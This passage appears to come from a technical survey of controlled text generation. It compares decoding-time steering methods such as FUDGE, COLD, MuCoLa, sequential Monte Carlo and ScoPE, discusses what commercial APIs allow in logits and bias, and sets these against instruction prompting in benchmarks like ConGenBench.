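The fine-tuned model also writes from left to right, yet it reached 93.0% for parts of speech and 100% for length, so left-to-right order cannot explain FUDGE's 27.0% and 46.9% on the same tasks. The fine-tuned model had learned which word to write next from many pairs of targets and sentences, which amounts to a better forecast. The spans task gives the best evidence that order matters, because fine-tuning did no better than FUDGE on it. The length result is less informative about Diffusion-LM, which can set the length directly while FUDGE has to forecast it.

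The experiment's small scale limits how far the result applies. Diffusion-LM had 80 million parameters and learned from 50,000 restaurant reviews of at most 64 tokens each. Such reviews repeat a few sentence patterns, which makes a parse tree easier to fill than in general English. PPLM and FUDGE steered a small left-to-right model that Li and colleagues also trained from scratch, so the comparison shows little about steering a large general model.

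Diffusion-LM was also a weaker language model. Its negative log-likelihood, a measure of prediction error, was at best 2.28 on the reviews, against 1.77 for a comparable left-to-right model. The gap was wider on a collection of 98,000 five-sentence stories, at 3.88 against 3.05. When a sentence had to contain certain information and match a parse tree, Diffusion-LM scored 74.8 for matching the tree, against 15.4 for FUDGE, but FUDGE's text scored clearly better on fluency, as measured by a separate language model.

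Generating 50 steered sentences took about 80 seconds with Diffusion-LM, 50 seconds with FUDGE and 80 minutes with PPLM, although PPLM ran without batching. Diffusion-LM's larger drawback is that it cannot steer an existing model such as GPT-2, so a user has to train a new language model and then a classifier on its noisy representations.

### Looking a few tokens ahead

An existing model can supply its own forecasts if it writes a short continuation before committing to a token. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2021), in *NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding*, built a search method on this idea, named after A*, a classic algorithm that ranks routes by the distance covered plus an estimate of the distance left. The method makes a text include required words or phrases. It keeps several candidate texts, as in beam search, and scores each one like this:

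score = log p(text so far) + λ₁ × progress on a required phrase + λ₂ × log p(a required phrase appears soon)

If the phrase is "apple tree" and the text ends in "apple", progress is one half. The method estimates the last term by having the base model continue the candidate for a few tokens and taking the highest probability the phrase has at any point in that continuation.

Suppose a sentence must contain "snow" and the next word could be "summer", with a probability of 40%, or "winter", with 20%. If the lookahead gives "snow" a probability of 1% after "summer" and 20% after "winter", then with λ₂ at 1 the method compares 0.004 with 0.04 and ranks "winter" higher. Ordinary greedy search would choose "summer". Wang and colleagues note that greedy search can miss a likely word that comes only after a less likely one.

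Lu and colleagues compared the lookahead method with their own earlier version, which had no lookahead. In one test, GPT-2, without further training, had to write questions that contained given keywords, began with a question word and had an auxiliary verb in second or third place. Lookahead raised the share of keywords included from 90.6% to 100%, and the overall human rating from 2.51 to 2.76 out of 3. When the task was to combine everyday concepts in a sentence, the share barely changed, from 96.7% to 97.1%, but the rating rose from 2.50 to 2.70. Forcing words into a sentence without planning can combine them absurdly. Given "ball", "dog", "mouth" and "run", an older search method wrote "A dog is run over by a ball and mouth agape", while the lookahead method wrote "A dog running with a ball in its mouth."

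Performance was best with a lookahead of about five to seven tokens and then declined, probably because a longer continuation is a less reliable guide to what the model will write. This range is long enough to prepare for a keyword but shorter than most sentences. Each extra token of lookahead requires another run of the base model for every candidate the method examines. In the concept test with untrained GPT-2, Lu and colleagues used only the simplest version, which follows a single greedy continuation, because the others took too much computation. Finding the best possible continuation is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

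### Sampling a whole sentence by its energy

Other researchers kept the left-to-right model but revised a complete draft as a whole instead of writing one token at a time. An energy function assigns lower values to better texts, and the goal is to sample texts with probability proportional to e^(−energy).

Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *COLD Decoding*, define the energy as a weighted sum of requirements:

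E = −(λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + …)

One f measures fluency, another how well the draft leads into a fixed ending, and another how many required words it contains. COLD works on soft tokens, which are lists of logits for every position, because a choice between whole words has no gradient:

1. GPT-2 XL writes a greedy draft, and COLD keeps the logits at each position.
2. COLD calculates the energy and its gradient with respect to all these logits.
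3. It moves the logits against the gradient and adds random noise. This kind of update, called Langevin dynamics, explores different texts instead of settling on the nearest good one.
4. It repeats this 2,000 times while reducing the noise.
5. It picks a word for each position from among those that GPT-2 XL considers likely at that point.

The last step runs from left to right again. Qin and colleagues added it because taking the highest logit at each position can produce text that is not fluent.

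"COLD Decoding" tested whether its method, COLD, could write a middle sentence connecting the beginning and end of a story. Human raters gave its stories 2.96 out of 5 for overall coherence, compared with 2.87 for an earlier gradient method and 2.70 for GPT-2 XL given only the beginning. In a keyword test, COLD included 94.5% of the required words, against 91.0% for NeuroLogic without lookahead, but rated lower for fluency, at 2.07 out of 3 against 2.53. COLD took 33.6 seconds on average to write one short sentence.

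Li and colleagues later tested Diffusion-LM on the same story task. It scored 7.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written sentences, while COLD scored 1.8, though Diffusion-LM had trained on similar stories, unlike COLD's base model. Here too, a left-to-right model did well once it had the information it needed. Trained to read the beginning and the ending before writing the middle, it scored 6.7, and human raters saw no significant difference between it and Diffusion-LM.

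*Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) introduces MuCoLa, which revises embeddings instead of logits. An embedding is much shorter than a list of 50,257 logits, so MuCoLa uses less memory. It could generate sequences of up to 500 tokens, whereas a version that used logits ran out of memory beyond 20. After each update, MuCoLa replaces every revised embedding with that of the nearest real token, because early trials without this step mostly produced garbled text.

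MuCoLa also treats requirements as limits, such as keeping the probability of toxicity below 0.01. While the text breaks a limit, MuCoLa keeps increasing the weight of that requirement. Once the text meets the limit, the weight gradually falls to zero, leaving only the language model's own probability to shape the text. The user therefore does not have to balance fluency against control by hand.

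Kumar and colleagues repeated the toxicity test from *DExperts* on GPT-2 Large:

| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| FUDGE | 37.1% | 13.0 |
| DExperts | 11.8% | 38.2 |
| MuCoLa | 8.8% | 29.9 |

FUDGE's text was the least varied, so its low perplexity probably reflects repetitive wording. In the keyword test that Qin and colleagues used, MuCoLa's coverage was 99.7% and its fluency rating was 2.29, between those of COLD and NeuroLogic.

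MuCoLa takes 15 to 20 times as long as left-to-right generation, and the user has to set the length of the text in advance. Its 50-token texts often ended in repetition. It failed about 90% of the time when required to produce a positive text containing a typically negative word, or the reverse. The experiments covered keywords, toxicity and sentiment, but did not test whether energy-based sampling can produce a specified parse tree.

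*Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2023) shows that COLD and MuCoLa are also flawed in theory, because neither converges to its target distribution, however long it runs. COLD's updates pass through mixtures that correspond to no real word, and the energy of those mixtures affects which texts it produces. MuCoLa returns to real tokens, but the gradient at those points does not determine the tokens' relative probabilities. In a toy language with two words, where the correct distribution can be calculated, COLD's distribution was far off, while MuCoLa's came close for some step sizes but never matched.

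Their remedy is an acceptance test, which PPLM also lacks. The sampler proposes a change and accepts it with a probability that depends on how probable the new text is relative to the old, and on how likely the sampler was to propose the change compared with its reverse. The corrected samplers generally produced more fluent text and met the requirements better.

### Keeping several unfinished texts

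Sequential Monte Carlo returns to left-to-right writing but works on several unfinished texts at once, so it can abandon a bad opening. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) shows why this is needed, using a ban on words of more than five letters. If a program only blocks tokens that break the rule immediately, the model may write "fixed mortg", which obeys the rule but has no sensible continuation. Given the opening "The Fed says", a model steered by sequential Monte Carlo wrote "it will buy $100B in debt per month."

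The method works as follows:

1. It starts several copies of the text, each with the same weight.
2. Each copy adds a token drawn from a proposal distribution Q, which may be the base model's own distribution or an adjusted one.
3. The method multiplies the copy's weight by [p(w | prefix) / Q(w | prefix)] × [new forecast / old forecast]. The first factor corrects for any difference between the proposal and the base model.
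4. When a few copies hold most of the weight, it draws a new set in proportion to the weights. It duplicates strong texts and drops weak ones.
5. When a text is complete, a score for the whole text replaces the last forecast.

In the earlier example, suppose 20 copies are running, ten with each opening. A few words later, the classifier can tell them apart and estimates 0.02 for texts that began with A and 0.001 for those that began with B. Dividing by the old estimate of 0.01 gives weights of 2 and 0.1. The new set will contain about 19 texts from A and one from B, the same 95% to 5% split that perfect forecasts would have produced at the start.

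The intermediate forecasts cancel in the final weight, leaving only the score for the complete text. A poor forecast therefore wastes copies, whereas in FUDGE the same error stays in the result. The method still approaches the same distribution as the number of copies grows, provided the forecast never rules out a text that could still succeed.

Lew and colleagues say their method takes about as much computation as beam search, partly because copies with the same beginning can share work. Unlike their method, beam search looks for the single most probable text, which can favor short endings. For "The Fed says", a thorough beam search returned only "no". LLaMA gives that ending a probability of about one in 125,000, but any particular longer ending is even less likely. Sampling avoids this preference because longer endings are together far more probable.

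Xefteri and colleagues used sequential Monte Carlo to steer text toward a given parse tree. The user supplies a complete tree with the words left blank, such as the tree for "There is always a chance". The method converts the tree into two labels per word. A parser that reads only the words so far estimates how well each unfinished text matches the labels, and a more accurate BERT parser scores the complete sentences.

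With 20 copies and the base model's own proposals, average F1 rose from 12.3 to 28.3 for GPT-2 Large and from 29.4 to 58.2 for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. Resampling cannot select a good text that no copy has produced, and the number of copies needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the structure. The researchers therefore adjusted the proposals with a simple table of which words are likely for the current and next part of speech in the tree. With this change and only six copies, GPT-2 Large reached 93.7 and Llama 3 about 93.

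Most of the improvement seems to come from the better proposals. GPT-2 Large already scored about 83 with very few copies, and using more than six copies added little. GPT-4 scored 53.3 when the prompt contained the tree and five examples, and only 70.2 when the example was a correct answer it could have copied.

The word table came from a fairly small collection of parsed text, and GPT-2 Large's sentences became repetitive. The user also has to specify the whole tree, including the exact number of words, and some sentences were still incomplete when they reached that number. Each copy needs its own runs of the base model and the parser, so six copies take roughly six times the computation of one, before any savings from sharing.

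### Newer diffusion models

Diffusion language models have grown since 2022, but *Syntax-Guided Diffusion Language Models with User-Integrated Personalization* (2025) still describes them as often behind left-to-right models in text quality. Its system, SynText, first uses one diffusion process to generate the syntax, then another to generate words that fit it. Because the structure is explicit before any words are generated, no classifier has to infer it from a partly written sentence.

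*Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026) steers a model like Diffusion-LM towards text that matches a regular expression, an exact pattern such as the format of a date. The method needs no training, whereas earlier guidance methods needed a new classifier for each pattern. *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies resampling to models that start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds.

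LLaDA is one of these masked models, and *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* uses it to control keywords, sentiment and length. The steering compares the model's logits with and without the user's request:

new logits = z₀ + (1 + γ) × (z₁ − z₀)

Here z₁ are the logits with the request, z₀ are the logits without it, and γ is the control strength. The formula resembles that of DExperts, but a single model supplies both sets of logits. During generation, a small controller chooses γ from 13 values between 0 and 3. It is trained by reinforcement learning to find the sequence of values that suits each task. On all three tasks, it balanced control and text quality better than a fixed strength did.

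The researchers reward the controller only for the finished text because a text that is still mostly blanks contains little information about how it will turn out. Diffusion models can revise more of a sentence than FUDGE can, but unfinished text is still difficult to judge.

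## Access to the model: what each method needs and what commercial services allow, 2020 to 2026

Most of the experiments described so far used models that researchers could download or train, but many of the strongest models run only on their developers' servers. Users reach these models through an application programming interface (API), which takes requests from a program and returns results. A steering method works with such a model only if the API provides what the method needs.

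### What each method needs

Of PPLM, FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts, only PPLM needs access to the inside of a model, although people often describe all four that way. PPLM calculates gradients through the model's hidden states, and the API for GPT-3 did not provide gradients when Yang and Klein published FUDGE. PPLM's classifiers also take the hidden states as input, so each one works with only one model. When Liu and colleagues applied PPLM to a larger version of GPT-2, they had to retrain its toxicity classifier.

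The other three methods need only logit access, but they need it at every step and for many tokens.

| Method | What it needs from the base model | Level of access | Same tokenizer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Hidden states and gradients | White-box | Uses the base model's own |
| FUDGE | Scores of the 200 most likely tokens | Logit | Required |
| GeDi | Scores of the whole vocabulary | Logit | Required |
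| DExperts | Scores of the most likely tokens, usually those that make up 90% of the probability | Logit | Required |
| Reward-augmented decoding | Scores of the 20 to 50 most likely tokens | Logit | Works less well without it |
| Rejection sampling | Finished texts | Text-only | Not needed |

COLD and MuCoLa, which use gradients to revise a whole draft, also need white-box access. Sequential Monte Carlo needs logit access for every copy of the text.

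Tokenizers matter because the small model has no single score to add for "superb" if it splits the word into "sup" and "erb" while the base model treats it as one token.

FUDGE also needs training texts from the base model, such as the 10 million GPT-2 passages that Yang and Klein used. Text-only access is enough to collect such passages, but buying them from a commercial service would be expensive. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists GPT-6 Sol, a mid-priced model, at $10 per million output tokens. If the passages averaged 80 tokens, they would total 800 million tokens and cost $8,000.

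### Steering with a few probabilities or a fixed bias

An API can give users read access to the logits by returning next-token probabilities, or write access by letting users change the logits. *Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* (Geng, Döner and colleagues, 2024) points out that many services offer one without full access to the other.

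With read access, a user can do the steering on their own machine. The user requests the probabilities for the next token, combines them with the attribute scores, draws a token and sends the longer text back. Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3 Ada this way with DExperts, although the API returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. DExperts cut the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%, about the same level as with GPT-2. Krause and colleagues published code for steering GPT-3 with GeDi through the API.

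If a service returns only five probabilities, FUDGE loses 195 of its 200 candidates. Suppose that the user wants a text about space and that the possible next tokens fall into three groups:

| Group of tokens | Combined base probability | Forecast of a text about space | Share after full FUDGE | Share with only the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five most likely | 70% | 5% | 44% | 100% |
| Less likely, closely related to space | 4% | 80% | 40% | 0% |
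| All others | 26% | 5% | 16% | 0% |

The forecasts for the top five tokens are equal, so they cancel and the steering has no effect. The tokens that would have changed the topic are missing from the list. Yang and Klein found only a small loss when they cut the candidates from 200 to 100, but they did not test fewer than 100.

A short list of candidate tokens does less harm when the aim is to avoid something, because the model only has to skip a few bad tokens. Reward-augmented decoding, for example, greatly reduced toxicity with 20 candidates. A short list is a bigger problem for rhyme, which may depend on one unlikely word that the list leaves out.

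Services usually give write access through a bias, a number they add to a token's logit. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models, allows values from −100, which should ban a token, to 100, which should force the model to produce it. FUDGE adds the log of its forecast to each logit, so in principle a user could send those logs as biases without seeing any probabilities. A forecast of 5% would become a bias of −3.0. But the user would not know which 200 tokens were most likely, and would have to score far more of the vocabulary.

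A bias also stays the same for the whole request, whereas FUDGE's forecasts change after every token. Geng and colleagues think a fixed bias works for rules that never change, such as a list of banned words, but not for rules that depend on what the model has already written. A fixed bias towards topic words would encourage repetition, as the bonuses in *Hafez* did.

The user can update the bias by requesting one token at a time. A 200-token reply then takes 200 requests, each of which must include the prompt and the reply so far. With a 100-token prompt, the requests grow from 100 to 299 tokens and total 39,900 input tokens, compared with 100 for an ordinary request. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, as they do for GPT-6 Sol, the steered reply costs about 37 times as much as an ordinary one, before any discount for repeated input.

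The cost of resending the reply grows with the square of its length. Geng and colleagues note that some systems make fewer requests by guessing several tokens ahead, but that the cost can remain high when the rules are complex.

### What services have allowed since GPT-3

OpenAI's newest models provide less access to probabilities than GPT-3 did.

| Year | Model | Probabilities returned per step | Fixed bias on tokens |
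|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GPT-3 Ada (OpenAI) | Top 100 | Not reported |
| 2024 | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | Top 5 | Yes |
| 2024 | PaLM 2 (Google) | Top 5 | Yes |
| 2024 | Claude 2.1 and Claude Instant (Anthropic) | None | No |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | None | Probably not |

The 2024 entries come from Geng and colleagues. Google and Anthropic have since replaced these models, so the entries do not show what the two companies allow today.

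OpenAI announced on September 3, 2026 that GPT-6 Astra would not support log probabilities. Users also cannot set its temperature or limit its sampling to the most probable tokens. Other reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, have similar limits. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". An unofficial summary of OpenAI's parameters, *openai chat completions*, lists token bias as unavailable with reasoning models and gives a maximum of 20 probabilities per step for other models.

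OpenAI is also retiring older models. Its reference page *Create chat completion* lists a shutdown date of October 23, 2026 for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. It lists no shutdown date for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are not reasoning models.

OpenAI gave no reason in its announcement for withholding the probabilities. One likely reason is commercial, since probabilities reveal more about a model than its text does and are therefore more useful to a competitor who wants to imitate it.

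Reasoning models make token-by-token steering harder. The probability of each token in the reply depends on the reasoning before it, which users often cannot see in full, so a discriminator that reads only the visible reply would miss part of the prefix. If a user requested one token at a time, the model might also have to reason again before each one.

### Editing the text that the model reads

A user with text-only access can still change the text that the model continues. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation for Black-box Language Models via Score-based Progressive Editor*, developed a method called ScoPE that does this in three steps:

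1. The commercial model writes a short block of text.
2. A small editor model on the user's machine replaces some of the tokens to bring the block closer to the desired attribute. It can revise the block several times.
3. The commercial model continues from the edited text, and the process repeats.

Language models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text, so each edit also influences later blocks. A 200-token reply would take ten requests with blocks of 20 tokens.

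The editor is a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. Yu and colleagues first train it on texts with the attribute. They then have a language model write continuations and train the editor to improve them according to a score. The score rewards tokens that fit the target texts, penalises repetition and can include a classifier's output.

In the main test, the models received openings from reviews of cameras, video games, groceries or music and had to continue them in the style of camera reviews. Yu and colleagues measured success with MAUVE, which scores how similar a set of generated texts is to a set of real ones, from 0 (least similar) to 1 (most similar).

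| Model and method | After camera openings | After music openings |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-002, unsteered | 0.784 | 0.047 |
| davinci-002 with ScoPE | 0.885 | 0.743 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, unsteered | 0.234 | 0.014 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with a written instruction | 0.311 | 0.165 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with ScoPE | 0.345 | 0.075 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with both | 0.430 | 0.322 |

ScoPE worked very well on davinci-002, a GPT-3 model without instruction training, even though its editor was trained on continuations from GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 rated the steered text more fluent in 61% to 82% of comparisons, depending on the type of opening.

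The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo were weaker. After music openings, a written instruction worked better than ScoPE, which also raised perplexity from 5.2 to 9.7. Using both gave the best control, with a perplexity of 7.2.

Yu and colleagues also compared ScoPE with methods that use logits, on the task of steering the sentiment of text from GPT-2 XL. They added a sentiment classifier to ScoPE's score and used a different classifier to measure accuracy.

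| Method | Negative openings, steered positive | Perplexity | Positive openings, steered negative | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 45.6% | 74.2 | 74.9% | 80.5 |
| DExperts | 61.8% | 123.8 | 90.5% | 44.8 |
| ScoPE | 63.6% | 12.6 | 81.8% | 12.8 |

ScoPE was about as accurate as DExperts in one direction and less accurate in the other, with much lower perplexity in both. It therefore controlled sentiment effectively with text-only access.

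The editor can replace tokens but not insert or delete them, which limits how far it can restructure a sentence. Training also becomes unstable when the openings differ greatly from the target texts, because the editor has to change so many words.

### Rewriting a draft under fixed rules

Geng and colleagues also let a commercial model write freely, but they wait until the draft is complete. A smaller model on the user's machine then rewrites this draft, or "sketch". Because the user has full access to the smaller model's logits, they can use constrained decoding to block every token that would break a rule.

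In the main test, the models had to extract facts from a text and express them as triplets such as "Mona Lisa, located in, Louvre Museum". Each part of a triplet had to come from a catalogue of 1.5 million entities and 857 relations. On one of the two datasets, Wiki-NRE, 45% of GPT-4's triplets contained at least one part that was not in the catalogue. The rules prevented the rewriting model, LLaMA-2-7B, from making this kind of error.

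The table gives F1 scores, which here combine the share of extracted facts that were correct with the share of correct facts that the model found.

| System | Wiki-NRE | SynthIE-text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43.6 | 45.2 |
| GPT-4, rewritten by LLaMA-2-7B | 46.1 | 52.4 |
| Claude | 30.8 | 26.8 |
| Claude, rewritten by LLaMA-2-7B | 34.8 | 42.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7B with the rules applied directly | 32.8 | 29.4 |
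| LLaMA-2-70B | 25.7 | 29.4 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, rewritten by LLaMA-2-7B | 32.5 | 43.6 |
| LLaMA-2-70B with the rules applied directly | 42.3 | 55.8 |

Rewriting raised every score, though GPT-4's gain on Wiki-NRE was within the margin of error. GPT-4 and LLaMA-2-7B also did better together than either alone. But LLaMA-2-70B improved much more when Geng and colleagues applied the rules to it directly, so rewriting is only a partial substitute for logit access.

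The rules also allow the model to choose the wrong name, as long as it is in the catalogue. Suppose the model is naming the museum that holds the Mona Lisa, and the catalogue contains "Louvre Museum" and "Musée d'Orsay" but not "Musée du Louvre". If the model has already written "Musée", it may have to finish with "d'Orsay", which is wrong. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping "Louvre Museum" as an alternative.

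Rewriting can also introduce new errors. When GPT-4 wrote out parse trees of sentences, rewriting its output raised the share of valid trees from 86.0% to 92.5%, but it also raised the share with missing words from 2.3% to 6.0%.

Geng and colleagues say that other constraining methods could replace theirs in the rewriting step. A user could presumably apply FUDGE or DExperts to the local model to change the tone of a draft, but they did not test this. The smaller local model would write the final text, which might lose some of the draft's quality.

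### Asking another model to judge each word

Raheem (2026), in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, uses a language model as the discriminator and communicates with it entirely in text. A process reward model scores each step of a piece of work instead of only the finished result. Here each step is a word, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, scores it from 0 to 1 for fairness and for fluency. Raheem tested three ways to use the judge:

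- **Selection:** the generator proposes several words and the judge picks the best.
- **Critique and revision:** the judge explains what is wrong with a word, and the generator tries again.
- **Self-audit:** the generator checks its own word against eight written principles, such as avoiding gender stereotypes. The judge only compares the scores of the original and revised words.

The main test had 100 English and 100 Urdu sentences, each with a missing word that invited a stereotype. These are the average fairness scores for English:

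| Generator | No intervention | Selection | Critique and revision | Self-audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.522 | 0.573 | 0.916 | 0.759 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.557 | 0.521 | 0.920 | 0.567 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.527 | 0.511 | 0.865 | 0.675 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.532 | 0.510 | 0.883 | 0.653 |

Selection did not help the three small models. Several of their candidates were often nearly the same word, so the judge had little to choose from. A critique described what the generator should change.

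The scores are less reliable than the large gains make them seem. The judge that guided the revisions also graded the results, and no humans rated them. The way the judge scored fairness is also debatable. One prompt described nurses looking to "the new lead surgeon". A continuation with "him" scored 0.30 and one with "her" scored 1.00, although neither pronoun is unfair by itself.

The gains were smaller when the models wrote 20 words of free text. On ten prompts, critique-and-revision and self-audit raised GPT-4o-mini's fairness score from 0.46 to about 0.65. The small models became much less fluent, probably because constant interruptions made it hard to form coherent sentences.

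Critique and revision took an average of 2.23 model calls per word in this test, or about 446 for a 200-word reply. Raheem tried to save calls by first prompting the generator to check whether a word could be biased. This reduced calls to the judge but added a generator call for every word, so the average rose to 2.72 calls per word. The check also worked poorly with Gemma 3, which flagged about 95% of words.

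Raheem suggests judging whole sentences instead, which would need fewer calls and let the model write without interruption. Judging complete texts would need only one request per draft and would amount to the ranking method that Dathathri and colleagues tried with GPT-2.

### Using an open-weight model instead

A user who downloads a model's weights has white-box access and can use any of these methods, but the best downloadable models are somewhat less capable than the best commercial ones.

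For a task that depends on steering, a somewhat weaker model with logit access may work better than a stronger one without it. In a test by Geng and colleagues, LLaMA-2-70B was much weaker than GPT-4 at extracting facts without constraints, but with the rules applied directly, it came close to the rewritten GPT-4 output on one dataset and scored higher on the other. That test involved strict formal rules, however, and logit access may matter less for an attribute that a closed model can produce on request.

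Running a large model also requires expensive hardware, and the steering method affects how much is needed. PPLM multiplies the computation, while DExperts adds very little if the base model is large. Developers often release small and large models with the same tokenizer, so a user can fine-tune the small ones as the expert and anti-expert.

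## Instruction-following models and prompting as the rival method, 2022 to 2026

GPT-2 could not follow instructions. Given the words "Write a cheerful passage about a lake", it would have continued them as if they were the start of a document, perhaps with more writing exercises. In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to follow instructions. ChatGPT came out that November and, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), packaged the same approach for general users. From then on, prompting was the easiest way to get a cheerful passage.

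### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning usually has two stages. Developers first fine-tune a base model on written requests paired with good responses, then train it further on people's preferences between its own responses. Ziegler and colleagues had used this kind of preference training in 2019 to make GPT-2's text more positive. Their model learned that single attribute, while an instruction-tuned model trains on many kinds of requests and learns to fit its text to the description in each one.

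A request to an instruction-tuned model does the same job as one of CTRL's control codes, but users can word it almost any way they like instead of choosing from a fixed list. If a user asks for formal English, the probability of "prefer" after "Do you" should rise without a prediction from a separate model, because the instruction-tuned model has learned how formal text usually continues.

Prompting requires only text access and no classifier training, so the user needs no labelled examples and can ask for attributes that nobody has ever labelled, such as being understandable to a five-year-old. The model also reads the whole request before it writes the first word, which helps with structure. In the Diffusion-LM experiments, fine-tuned models that read the target in advance did far better than FUDGE at controlling parts of speech and length.

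A user who relies on prompting gives up the numerical setting for control strength. FUDGE users can double the weight of the classifier's forecast, but someone writing a prompt can only add a word like "very" and check the result. The model may also follow the request incorrectly or only in part.

### ConGenBench: prompting against steering in 2024

In *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, Ashok and Póczos (2024) asked whether steering still helps once a model can follow instructions. They built ConGenBench from 17 sets of writing tasks and 18 sets of labelled text for training classifiers, and used part of it to compare nine methods and baselines. Their main model was Mistral-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with seven billion parameters.

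Most of the tasks gave the model an opening to continue. The prompts were very plain, and Ashok and Póczos did not try to improve their wording. The zero-shot version added a line such as "Continue the prompt and make the output have a positive sentiment", and the few-shot version also included two worked examples. FUDGE's classifier was trained on text generated by the model it would steer, as the theory requires.

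Each method continued 50 openings per task, or 20 in the topic test, which used PPLM's openings and asked for world news. Three paid annotators rated every text from 1 to 10 for the attribute and for fluency. Ashok also wrote continuations by hand for comparison. These are the average attribute ratings for Mistral-7B-Instruct:

| Method | Not toxic | Positive | World news | Sensationalist | Exciting |
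|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writer | 7.92 | 8.04 | 7.84 | 7.24 | 7.44 |
| Zero-shot prompting | 7.86 | 8.11 | 7.89 | 7.20 | 7.53 |
| Few-shot prompting | 7.72 | 7.69 | 7.72 | 7.04 | 7.55 |
| FUDGE | 7.35 | 7.49 | 7.14 | 7.18 | 6.97 |
| NeuroLogic with lookahead | 7.48 | 7.53 | 7.21 | 6.93 | 7.03 |
| Reranking | 6.56 | 7.67 | 7.16 | 6.75 | 6.75 |

Zero-shot prompting beat FUDGE on all five tasks, and its text was also slightly more fluent. The gaps are larger than they look because the annotators used only a narrow part of the ten-point scale. On the topic task, Mistral's unsteered text scored 6.79 and the human writer scored 7.84. FUDGE closed a third of that gap, and prompting closed all of it. The sensationalism task provides little evidence about either method because the unsteered text already scored 7.08.

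Instruction tuning had not made Mistral harder to steer. With the base version, FUDGE scored 7.38 for avoiding toxicity and 7.63 for positive sentiment, about the same as with the instruction-tuned version. Prompting also did better than FUDGE when Ashok and Póczos repeated these two tests with the Falcon and MPT models. Air-Decoding, which had scored highest in its developers' own sentiment test, scored lowest of the four steering methods on every task.

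Prompting was less effective at producing irony. On the task of writing a very short ironic story, the human writer scored 7.91, zero-shot prompting scored 7.65, and a model that had not been asked for irony scored 6.92. Ashok and Póczos could not include steering methods in this comparison because FUDGE and NeuroLogic took too long to run.

The comparison presents prompting and steering as alternatives, although a user with logit access could do both. It also used a single human writer, whom Ashok and Póczos describe as approximating average human performance, not the best possible.

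They then tested structure. A program checked whether each continuation had the required number of words, sentences or parts of speech. FUDGE was not among the methods in this test. The results for the openings from the toxicity task include:

| Requirement | Reranking | Zero-shot prompting | NeuroLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 words | 2% | 78% | 8% |
| Exactly 5 words | 2% | 12% | 3% |
| Exactly 10 words | 0% | 14% | 9% |
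| Exactly 1 sentence | 6% | 88% | 50% |
| Exactly 2 sentences | 62% | 92% | 100% |
| Exactly 1 noun | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Exactly 2 verbs | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No pronouns | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Mistral could keep its text short when asked, but it rarely wrote exactly the number of words requested. To write exactly five words, a model has to keep count and find a phrase that can end on the fifth word.

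The last three rows look suspicious. It would be strange if no method ever produced a text with exactly two verbs, and stranger if no text from any method contained a pronoun. A checker that failed to recognise any parts of speech would produce these figures. The word and sentence counts do not have this problem, so they are better evidence that prompting was weak on structure.

### The opposite result, with models from 2023

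In their large comparison, Lorandi and Belz concluded instead that specialised techniques consistently outperform general-purpose language models. The comparison includes two prompted models, LLaMa2 70B Chat and Falcon 40B Instruct. The other ten systems include PPLM, GeDi, DExperts and Prior CTG, which controls GPT-2 Medium through trained prefixes.

Every system continued 7,231 openings from four collections, including 5,000 neutral snippets of web text. Lorandi and Belz ran everything three times with different random seeds. For each attribute, they averaged the results of three classifiers. A text that needed both a sentiment and a topic counted as a success only if a majority of the classifiers detected each one.

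| System | Sentiment | Topic | Both at once | Seconds per text, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.6% | 84.3% | 53.9% | 0.35 |
| GeDi | 91.2% | 84.0% | not tested | 2.84 |
| LLaMa2 70B, zero-shot | 90.7% | 55.6% | 48.4% | 1.91 |
| LLaMa2 70B, few-shot | 82.1% | 51.1% | 39.3% | 2.41 |
| Falcon 40B, zero-shot | 79.8% | 45.9% | 29.3% | 1.37 |
| PPLM | 73.8% | 72.1% | 51.9% | 37.42 |
| DExperts | 50.4% | not tested | not tested | 0.19 |

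PPLM with GPT-2 Medium beat LLaMa2 70B at controlling topic by more than 16 points, although GPT-2 Medium is about two hundred times smaller. LLaMa2 70B did better at controlling sentiment. PPLM took about twenty times as long per text but needed only about 1.5 gigabytes of memory, compared with 138 for LLaMa2 70B.

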